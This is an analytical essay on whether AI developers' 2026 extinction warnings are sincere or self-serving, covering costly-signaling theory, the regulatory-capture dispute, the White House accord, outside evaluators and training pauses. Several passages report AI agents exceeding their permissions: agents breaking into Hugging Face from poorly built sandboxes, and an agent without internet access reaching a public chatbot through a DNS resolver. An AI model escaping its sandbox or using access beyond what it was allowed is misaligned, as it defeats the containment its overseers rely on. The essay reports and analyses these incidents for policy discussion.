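The charge of regulatory capture became a public quarrel in October 2025. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a passage quoted by 404 Media. He wanted companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting startups.

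Sacks's argument relies on the fact that many costs of obeying a rule are the same for every company. If the required tests and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but half for a startup that brings in $40 million. The large company might then welcome the rule despite the cost, because it hurts challengers more.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

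A company can get on well with a government and still want rules that favour it, so none of this really answers Sacks. A better answer is that the rules mostly don't cover startups. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers, and Anthropic says its federal proposals would apply only to frontier models. A small firm that builds an app on somebody else's model would have nothing to file. Sacks's charge still holds for a startup that hopes to become a frontier developer, because it would bear the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

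People who want regulation worry about capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no new rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a libertarian version of the complaint, arguing that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. That could be true even if everyone spreading the fear is sincere.

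### Attention to present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" talking about existential risk at the expense of dangers that already exist. Her main example was the AI that armed forces already use to kill people. She thinks the industry is more comfortable discussing an unproven threat than surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres.

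Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this charge. Amodei complained in January that the public worried too much about data centres' water use, but he built his September essay around a hacking incident, which is on Shoker's own list. Her main example is military use, and Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon over the safeguards on its models. Whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms is a separate question that researchers can test by experiment.

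### Doubts about the risk itself

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and isn't worried about extinction. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He is right about the sandboxes, but his claim about the agents is weaker, since nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face. His claim that such incidents are preventable is also less reassuring because one of the richest companies in the field didn't stop this one.

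Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CBS that "there is a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). He accepts that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, but regards safety as an engineering problem. He said the people stirring up fear must have ulterior reasons, though he didn't know what they were. Days later he called the existential worries a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

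Huang's forecast of zero is too confident for a technology that keeps surprising its makers, and it only runs to 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Most of that risk could fall after 2030, so reaching that year safely might be only weak evidence against his estimate.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill every human, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. His objection is a problem for people who predict extinction, because they often describe the ability that would make it possible better than the steps that would lead to it. It matters much less for Amodei's September warning, in which a swarm of agents does hundreds of billions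 of dollars in damage but humanity survives.

These critics have interests as well. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and LeCun now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should discount these critics' reassurances to a similar degree. The doubts of Marcus and others with less at stake then count for more.

The doubters also contradict each other, so their charges can't all be right, though one charge may be. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", but he also calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting too many laws, while Huang says the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

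### Alexander's three replies

Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued against SURA, responded to the charges of marketing, distraction and capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He considers all of them clearly false and gives three reasons.

First, experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent thought AI safety research should be a higher priority.

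This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because people who build AI systems have no special training in forecasting what societies will do with them, and those who are already worried may be more likely to answer such a survey. The answers also combine extinction with loss of power, so they don't show how many researchers expect everyone to die. They can't support the more specific warnings of 2026, such as Amodei's estimate that a dangerous swarm might be six to twelve months away.

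The experts Alexander names differ in how independent they are of the AI companies. Bengio is an academic and fits the argument well. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak about the danger. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later estimated an about even chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. But in September 2026 OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation, so he is no longer much of an outsider.

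Even if the experts were completely independent, that wouldn't explain why the companies repeat what they say. Economists have an old story about American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. Nobody could infer the bootleggers' motives from the Baptists' sincerity.

Alexander's second reason, which bears more directly on motive, is that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He debated it at length with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former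 public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs under an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

So Amodei did not invent his 2026 call for coordination to help a share sale. Altman was also writing about his worries over superintelligence on his blog in 2015, before his company existed. But a person can start out sincere and later learn that the same warnings are good for business. After five years of running a company whose reputation depends on taking AI risk seriously, Amodei may find it easier to conclude that Anthropic should keep building. His early statements show that he believed in the danger, but not that he has weighed his own company's part in it fairly.

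The third reason is that a plot of this kind would be incredibly stupid. The autumn of 2026 offers a good deal of evidence for this. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought that the fallout from Coxon's warning could sink a $2.3 trillion share sale, as Duprey (2026) reported in *Chamath Palihapitiya*. Sacks said regulators must pause the sale until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic asking it to pause the sale and cited its own "unusually direct public statements" about the danger, according to Scherer (2026), in *Block the IPO*. Anthropic told investors in its filing that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. (Lawyers put nearly every conceivable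 misfortune into such filings, so this last item deserves less weight than the others.)

Despite this, Anthropic listed its shares in November in the largest offering on record, and the Associated Press put the company's value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is less than $2.3 trillion, but many things besides warnings affect a share price. The warnings created trouble for Anthropic without ruining it, and they may have attracted some buyers. Even if they did more harm than good, they could still have been a deliberate strategy, since companies often run bad advertising campaigns.

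Alexander's reasons are strong against the claim that the companies made the danger up, but weaker against the claim that they use a real danger to their advantage. A warning can be true even if the company giving it has mixed motives. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but anyone can check fire records to see how often houses burn down. The companies' motives matter most when outsiders can't check the warnings, as with models that only the companies' own staff have seen.

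### How an act can show sincerity

When outsiders can't check a claim, they can look at what the speaker has risked on it. Political scientists developed much of this theory to explain how states try to convince each other of their intentions. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the underlying problem, which is that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know when others can see they have reason to lie, and in the worst case this leads to a war that neither side wanted.

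An act is good evidence that a company is sincere when bluffing companies are much less likely than sincere ones to do it, whatever the size of the sacrifice. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If 90 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of bluffing ones would give an alarming speech, hearing the speech raises the listener's estimate of sincerity only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 40 per cent of sincere companies but only 5 per cent of bluffing ones would delay a valuable product, seeing the delay raises the estimate from 50 to 89 per cent.

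*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm "if they back down", and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from the paper |
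|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Sunk costs don't quite fit the definition, since a company that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. They are still informative because a company that was bluffing would have been less willing to spend it. Reducible costs are lower for an honest company. If it really means to make its models understandable, it may recover some of its investment through better products, while a company that is pretending recovers nothing.

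### The paper that angered Altman

The paper compared OpenAI and Anthropic as its example of private companies. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card" describing the model's risks and the tests it had undergone. Researchers thought well of the card, but Imbrie and his co-authors judged that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch had led rivals to rush or bypass their own safety reviews, and Google had created a fast-track "green lane" for approving products.

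The paper judged Anthropic more favorably. It argued that Anthropic, by holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, had shown that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. The Decoder quotes this line in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The paper classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it might have earned in the meantime.

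That reading was generous, because few outsiders knew about Claude in 2022 and the delay could persuade them only after Anthropic had told them about it. It is also hard to estimate how much revenue a little-known company gave up by holding back its first chatbot for a few months. Still, the comparison applied the theory fairly, since publishing a document about risks costs a developer much less than keeping a product off the market.

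Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was also on OpenAI's board. Altman met her to complain about the paper a few weeks before the board fired him in November 2023. In an email to colleagues, which the New York Times saw, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers.

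Toner later said that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board, as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman called his own approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The paper was probably not the main cause of his dismissal, since Toner said that four directors had stopped believing him after years of misleading explanations. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. OpenAI's new directors later said that an outside law firm's review had found that no safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

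Altman's complaint fits the theory surprisingly well. A director's criticism of her own company is more credible because she has something to lose by making it. The complaint also partly supports the doubters. Altman treated a reputation for safety as worth defending while regulators were watching, and a company with such a reputation to protect has a reason to look careful whether or not it is.

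### What the companies have given up

Essays and speeches are the weakest evidence. They can commit a leader to a course of action if they contain a definite promise, but most of the promises are conditional. Umoh points out that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on the whole industry coordinating. A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do too doesn't have to change anything until they agree.

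Altman's words are harder to interpret than Amodei's. In April he mocked another company's warning as marketing, but by September he was telling the United Nations Security Council about the dangers himself. He may have changed his mind after the July break-in, as many people did, and he may also have seen that his company needed to say something.

Delaying training is better evidence that a company believes its warnings than a speech is, because the company gives up more. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic continued its research and its shares rose, so a company that didn't believe its own warnings might well have done the same. When asked in September what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. That was a reasonable answer, but it also shows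 that a pause is useful in public relations.

Anthropic has lost business over a principle. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would soon move the rest, after the two fell out over safeguards on military use. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the government's changes of mind about Mythos as part of the same dispute. A company that cared only about sales would probably have satisfied such a customer. But because the dispute was about military use of AI, it is better evidence that Anthropic will give up business for its principles in general than that it expects a catastrophe.

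Outside evaluators are a promising test of the companies' warnings because they can contradict the company that gives them access. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low at the time, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A company whose warnings were a bluff would rather not let outsiders reach and publish that conclusion shortly before a share sale. This is weaker evidence when the company chooses which records the evaluators see or which findings they may publish, and Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version.

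The evidence from lawmaking is mixed. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls the bill "a bad joke" and an attempt by Anthropic to write its own laws.

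The bill's threshold of fifty casualties is low compared with extinction, but its requirement that the danger be "imminent" is a weakness. Amodei has argued for months that evidence of danger will arrive late and that legislatures act slowly, yet under this bill a regulator would have to wait until the danger was close. The draft would also have overridden a lot of state law. For that reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks it was not clearly better than passing nothing, although parts of it were stronger than the rival FRONTIER Act. Huang's charge that the companies want relief from existing laws seems more plausible here than Sacks's charge that they want more laws.

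Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, and that some of its ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes him and objects that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic kept the draft modest because it wanted something to pass. President Trump calls talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", so a bluffing company could have demanded a very strict law, knowing it would never have to obey one. But a company that wanted a weak law would probably also write a modest draft, so the bill doesn't settle whether the company's warnings are credible.

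People who left the companies made the clearest sacrifices. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value because he had resigned two months before his shares were due to vest. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. It is hard to see either of them as part of a sales campaign.

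The people who resigned could still be wrong. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, and giving up money shows that people believe their warnings, but not that the warnings are true. Umoh adds that the longer people take part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are dissenting on principle or trying to clear their own names. This concern applies less to Coxon than it would to a founder.

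Employees who stayed have said similar things. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's staff really do believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, said that more senior people at AI developers were generally more worried. Senior staff know more, which makes this alarming, but they also tend to own more shares. The warnings could have hurt employees financially by endangering the share sale, or benefited them by advertising the product. The people who resigned avoid this problem, so their statements are better evidence of what insiders believe.

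### Whether a release shows confidence

The same test applies when a company puts a model on sale. Developers tend to present a launch as a sign that they have checked the model and found it safe enough, but they also need the money. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings revealed nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of them stretching into the 2030s. A frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens its most profitable period.

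If 95 per cent of companies that were confident in a model would release it, and commercial pressure would lead 80 per cent of doubtful companies to do the same, then a release raises the probability that a company is confident from an assumed 50 per cent to only 54 per cent, which makes it about as informative as the alarming speech.

A launch is some evidence of which harms a company expects to be blamed for. If OpenAI thought a model would cause an obvious disaster within a month, it would withhold the model out of self-interest alone, because everybody would know whom to blame. Self-interest protects less against harm that builds up slowly, can't be traced to one developer, or might have been caused by another company anyway. Launching one model also reveals little about the company's opinion of a stronger one that it is still using internally.

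The conditions of a release are more informative. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that were bound to annoy some paying customers with harmless requests. A company responding only to commercial pressure would have been less likely to accept that. OpenAI likewise lost sales when it halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns in autumn 2026, though it also had a reputation to protect after the damage from the July break-in.

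Developers could make their launches more informative by publishing, before testing a model, the results that would stop its release. Outsiders could then at least check a released model against the stated limit, and a company whose model exceeded the limit would have to choose publicly between holding it back and breaking its commitment.

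## What the warnings have changed in policy and company practice

Two famous warnings about AI risk in 2023 do not seem to have stopped any company from training its next model, but they probably helped to create the government institutes that now test such models.

### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted a six-month pause, and a government moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop by themselves. The labs didn't stop, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July, before the six months were over.

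The extinction statement of May 2023 contained no specific demands, but the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded the next day. About a week later he announced a summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park in November. Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test advanced models. The British one became the AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos and Astra in 2026. It grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had announced in April 2023, so the extinction statement can't have been the only reason for its creation.

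Governments' interest in the danger then faded. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. But at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The American delegation promoted AI exports there and argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Public warnings continued throughout those three years but weren't enough to keep governments interested.

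### July to December 2026

A great deal more happened in the second half of 2026, and much of it came in a few weeks of September.

| Date | Event | Force and result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | Voluntary: it stops training for two weeks |
| 28 July | Staff of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* | A request to the US government |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Voluntary and carried out; Astra comes out on 3 September |
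| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Members of Congress promote or promise bills |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman soon supports it | Voluntary: both companies promise access for outside evaluators |
| Week of 21 September | Altman addresses the UN Security Council | A proposal for shared standards |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has stopped training again | Voluntary and carried out |
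| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 November | Amodei sets out five principles for legislation | A proposal; Anthropic takes some first steps voluntarily |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | A proposal |

None of these events created a legal duty, and most of the binding rules that American developers face have other origins. California and New York enacted their main laws on frontier AI in 2025, before these events.

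Altman told reporters that week that OpenAI had helped to shape the language of the employees' letter, and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore decent evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were prepared to support, but weaker evidence of staff pressure on them.

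### Congress reacts and the White House signs

Coxon's resignation got a faster political response. Representative Lori Trahan cited it in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish oversight of advanced models, The Next Web reported. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until safety rules exist. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". But at the end of November, when Amodei described what such a law should contain, Congress had still not passed one.

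The administration was much less receptive. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Emil Michael of the Pentagon called the fears a "doom loop" and thought the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harm. President Trump has dismissed the risk to humanity as a hoax.

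Three weeks later, Trump nevertheless met with the heads of the industry to sign a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

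Twelve days before the signing, Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Trump in effect said yes when he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", but David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

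The accord doesn't require anybody to slow down, which probably explains why Mark Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could sign it along with Amodei. It may still be useful, because a company that later refuses to admit outside evaluators would have to explain why it had promised the president otherwise. But the promise is so general that a company could hire a friendly auditor for a week and say it had complied.

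The administration has been much stricter about individual releases. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the White House became the industry's gatekeeper, a role Axios calls unprecedented. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release. That month, his government also used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which took the model off the market for weeks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models that was in place by October. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

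The administration has therefore done more to control releases than Congress has, even though the president calls the risk a hoax. It seems to have acted because of hacking, which officials could see demonstrated and which threatens national security in a familiar way. This is some evidence that a sceptical government responds more to a specific warning about one model, with proof, than to a general warning about extinction. For the people who wanted regulation, the success is somewhat awkward, because nobody can hold the government to rules that it keeps secret.

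### Evaluators with badges and laptops

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the same access as employees. OpenAI had followed with the same commitment by 16 September, Huamani reported. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

As Amodei describes the job, embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge how well its models are aligned. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. This is an improvement on testing a model just before its launch, since the worst problems of 2026 began during training and internal tests. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, so the company has at least begun to carry out its promise.

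Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and the regulator can punish it for what they find. METR has no such powers. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous training run can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but can't stop the run. Much therefore depends on the contract, especially on what the evaluators may publish and what happens if the company ends the arrangement early. Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would keep companies from ending the arrangement and might also settle what evaluators may publish.

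### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pauses are the most substantial action any developer took in these months. The first began in late July, after the company discovered the Hugging Face attack, and lasted two weeks. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, describes new precautions covering the security of its research environments, the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research. Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

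The new precautions failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent without permission to use the internet was doing a test that involved searching for information. It could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into computers' numeric addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped as well. Inference means running a trained model, so this pause also stopped OpenAI's own research with those models. Anthropic's delay in November let such research continue.

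OpenAI set two conditions for resuming, but no date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then try again to break its own system. These conditions are sensible for repairing a sandbox, but they have little to do with pacing in the sense Amodei and Altman use, because a pause that ends when the network is secure leaves little time to work out whether the model would try to escape from it. The pause could have been very short if the engineers had found the fault quickly.

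OpenAI later said it had stopped "at a real competitive cost". Many people in the industry had treated it as nearly impossible for a leading company to stop on its own and survive. But the two pauses are good evidence that one can, though not that it could stop for a year.

### Two proposals on one day

*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman published new proposals within hours of each other on 30 November, four years to the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

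Amodei's proposals are for American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement by making companies wait before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. His fifth principle is to pace the development of frontier models itself. Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions from the essay. Federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further, and obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes.

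Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily, but its waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Altman and Greg Brockman propose capability thresholds that a developer may pass only with proof of its safeguards. They want all AI labs to agree on the thresholds, which could rise as people become more capable. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a text-prediction score that its chief scientist had proposed and that the company regards as the "closest approximation of model IQ" it has. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and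 Brockman don't say where that threshold is, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

Amodei's waiting period limits how fast models can improve each other, but a company that observed each wait could still reach any level of capability. OpenAI's thresholds limit how capable a model may be and don't limit how fast a company reaches each one. Suppose a lab needs six new models to get from today's systems to superintelligence. A 60-day wait after each would delay superintelligence, but wouldn't require anyone to understand the last model before the lab built the next. With a threshold after the third model, the lab might reach that point within months and then stay there for years. The two plans are compatible and would work better together.

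### How far OpenAI and Anthropic have converged

In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman compared Anthropic's warnings to selling bomb shelters. By December, both companies had delayed training, and they agreed that AI should advance more slowly than it could, that outsiders should work inside the labs, and that national rules and international cooperation were necessary.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had published a plan for mandatory national safety requirements days before Amodei's September essay, Huamani reported, so the company wasn't simply copying its rival. Lehane wrote that international approaches should cover "when and how development should slow or stop", and that OpenAI would work with other labs with or without government support. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum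 speed for much longer.

OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about who may block a release. The companies published plans for regulation eight days apart in June. Under OpenAI's plan, the outside evaluator cannot block a deployment, while under Anthropic's, the government can block or reverse one that fails its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, called this a sharp difference. It also pointed out that most of what OpenAI's system needs, such as defined thresholds and qualified assessors, didn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

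OpenAI has since moved some way towards Anthropic's position. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon" and said that pacing should combine joint action by the labs with government measures. A rule that developers must prove their safeguards before crossing a threshold makes sense only if somebody can reject the proof, and OpenAI's 30 November publication still did not include a body to do that.

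Lobbying is a better guide than policy papers to what a company will accept. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards governments have not yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. As long as there is no national rule, defeating a state's audit proposal leaves that state without an audit requirement, though a company can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty different ones.

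Anthropic's position on state law hasn't been consistent either. In June it wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as strict. In October its draft bill would have overridden many of those rules, and by the end of November Amodei was again asking for a federal floor. This latest position is the clearest, and people who distrust the company will want to see whether its next draft bill matches it.

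OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on public access than their leaders' speeches suggest. OpenAI sells Astra to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models. But OpenAI's October paper describes a "defender's window", a short period when defenders can use advanced AI to repair software before the ability to attack it spreads widely. Anthropic gave almost the same reason for restricting Mythos. The companies now differ mainly on how many people to vet for their most permissive hacking tools and how much access everyone else should get in the meantime.

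### Warnings or accidents

Almost all these changes came after the Hugging Face attack, but so did the loudest warnings. The employees' letter appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It is therefore hard to tell whether companies and officials were responding to the attack or to the warnings about it.

The companies' own explanations suggest that the accident, more than the warnings, prompted the changes. OpenAI's August statement attributed its new precautions to the attack and the early test results on Astra, and both of the company's pauses followed escapes. According to Axios, Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". However, he may find it easier to credit an accident than a rival whose warnings he had mocked.

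But some of the demands came before the attack, so it can't explain them. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. Six days later Amodei asked for mandatory testing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He does give the attack as one of two reasons for later moving from calling for tests to calling for a slowdown. The reaction to Coxon also suggests that warnings have some effect of their own, because Trahan was responding to Coxon's posts seven weeks after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack.

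The measures themselves are another clue to whether the accident or the warnings prompted them. An escape from a sandbox is mainly a reason to build a better sandbox and have it inspected, while a forecast that AI may soon outrun human control is a reason to slow down. OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord are mostly about containment, controls and audits, so they fit the accident better. The proposals of 30 November fit the warnings better, but apart from Anthropic's short waits they remain proposals. There is some overlap, since outside evaluators appear in both Amodei's essay and the accord signed 17 days later. Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps but doesn't claim to have inspired them.

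Dated drafts would be better evidence of what caused these changes than public statements. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, so if the employees were already circulating their letter in June, the attack didn't cause it, though it may have brought it more signatures. Early versions of the accord and records of meetings would show whether the evaluators were added to the text before or after 12 September, and who asked for them.

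Researchers could also compare what officials did at different times. Between 10 June and 20 July there were prominent warnings but no publicly known accident on the scale of Hugging Face. If few members of Congress mentioned the danger in those weeks and many did in the six weeks after 21 July, the accident probably mattered more than the warnings. Counting bills would be misleading because Congress is away for much of August, but members still issue written statements then.

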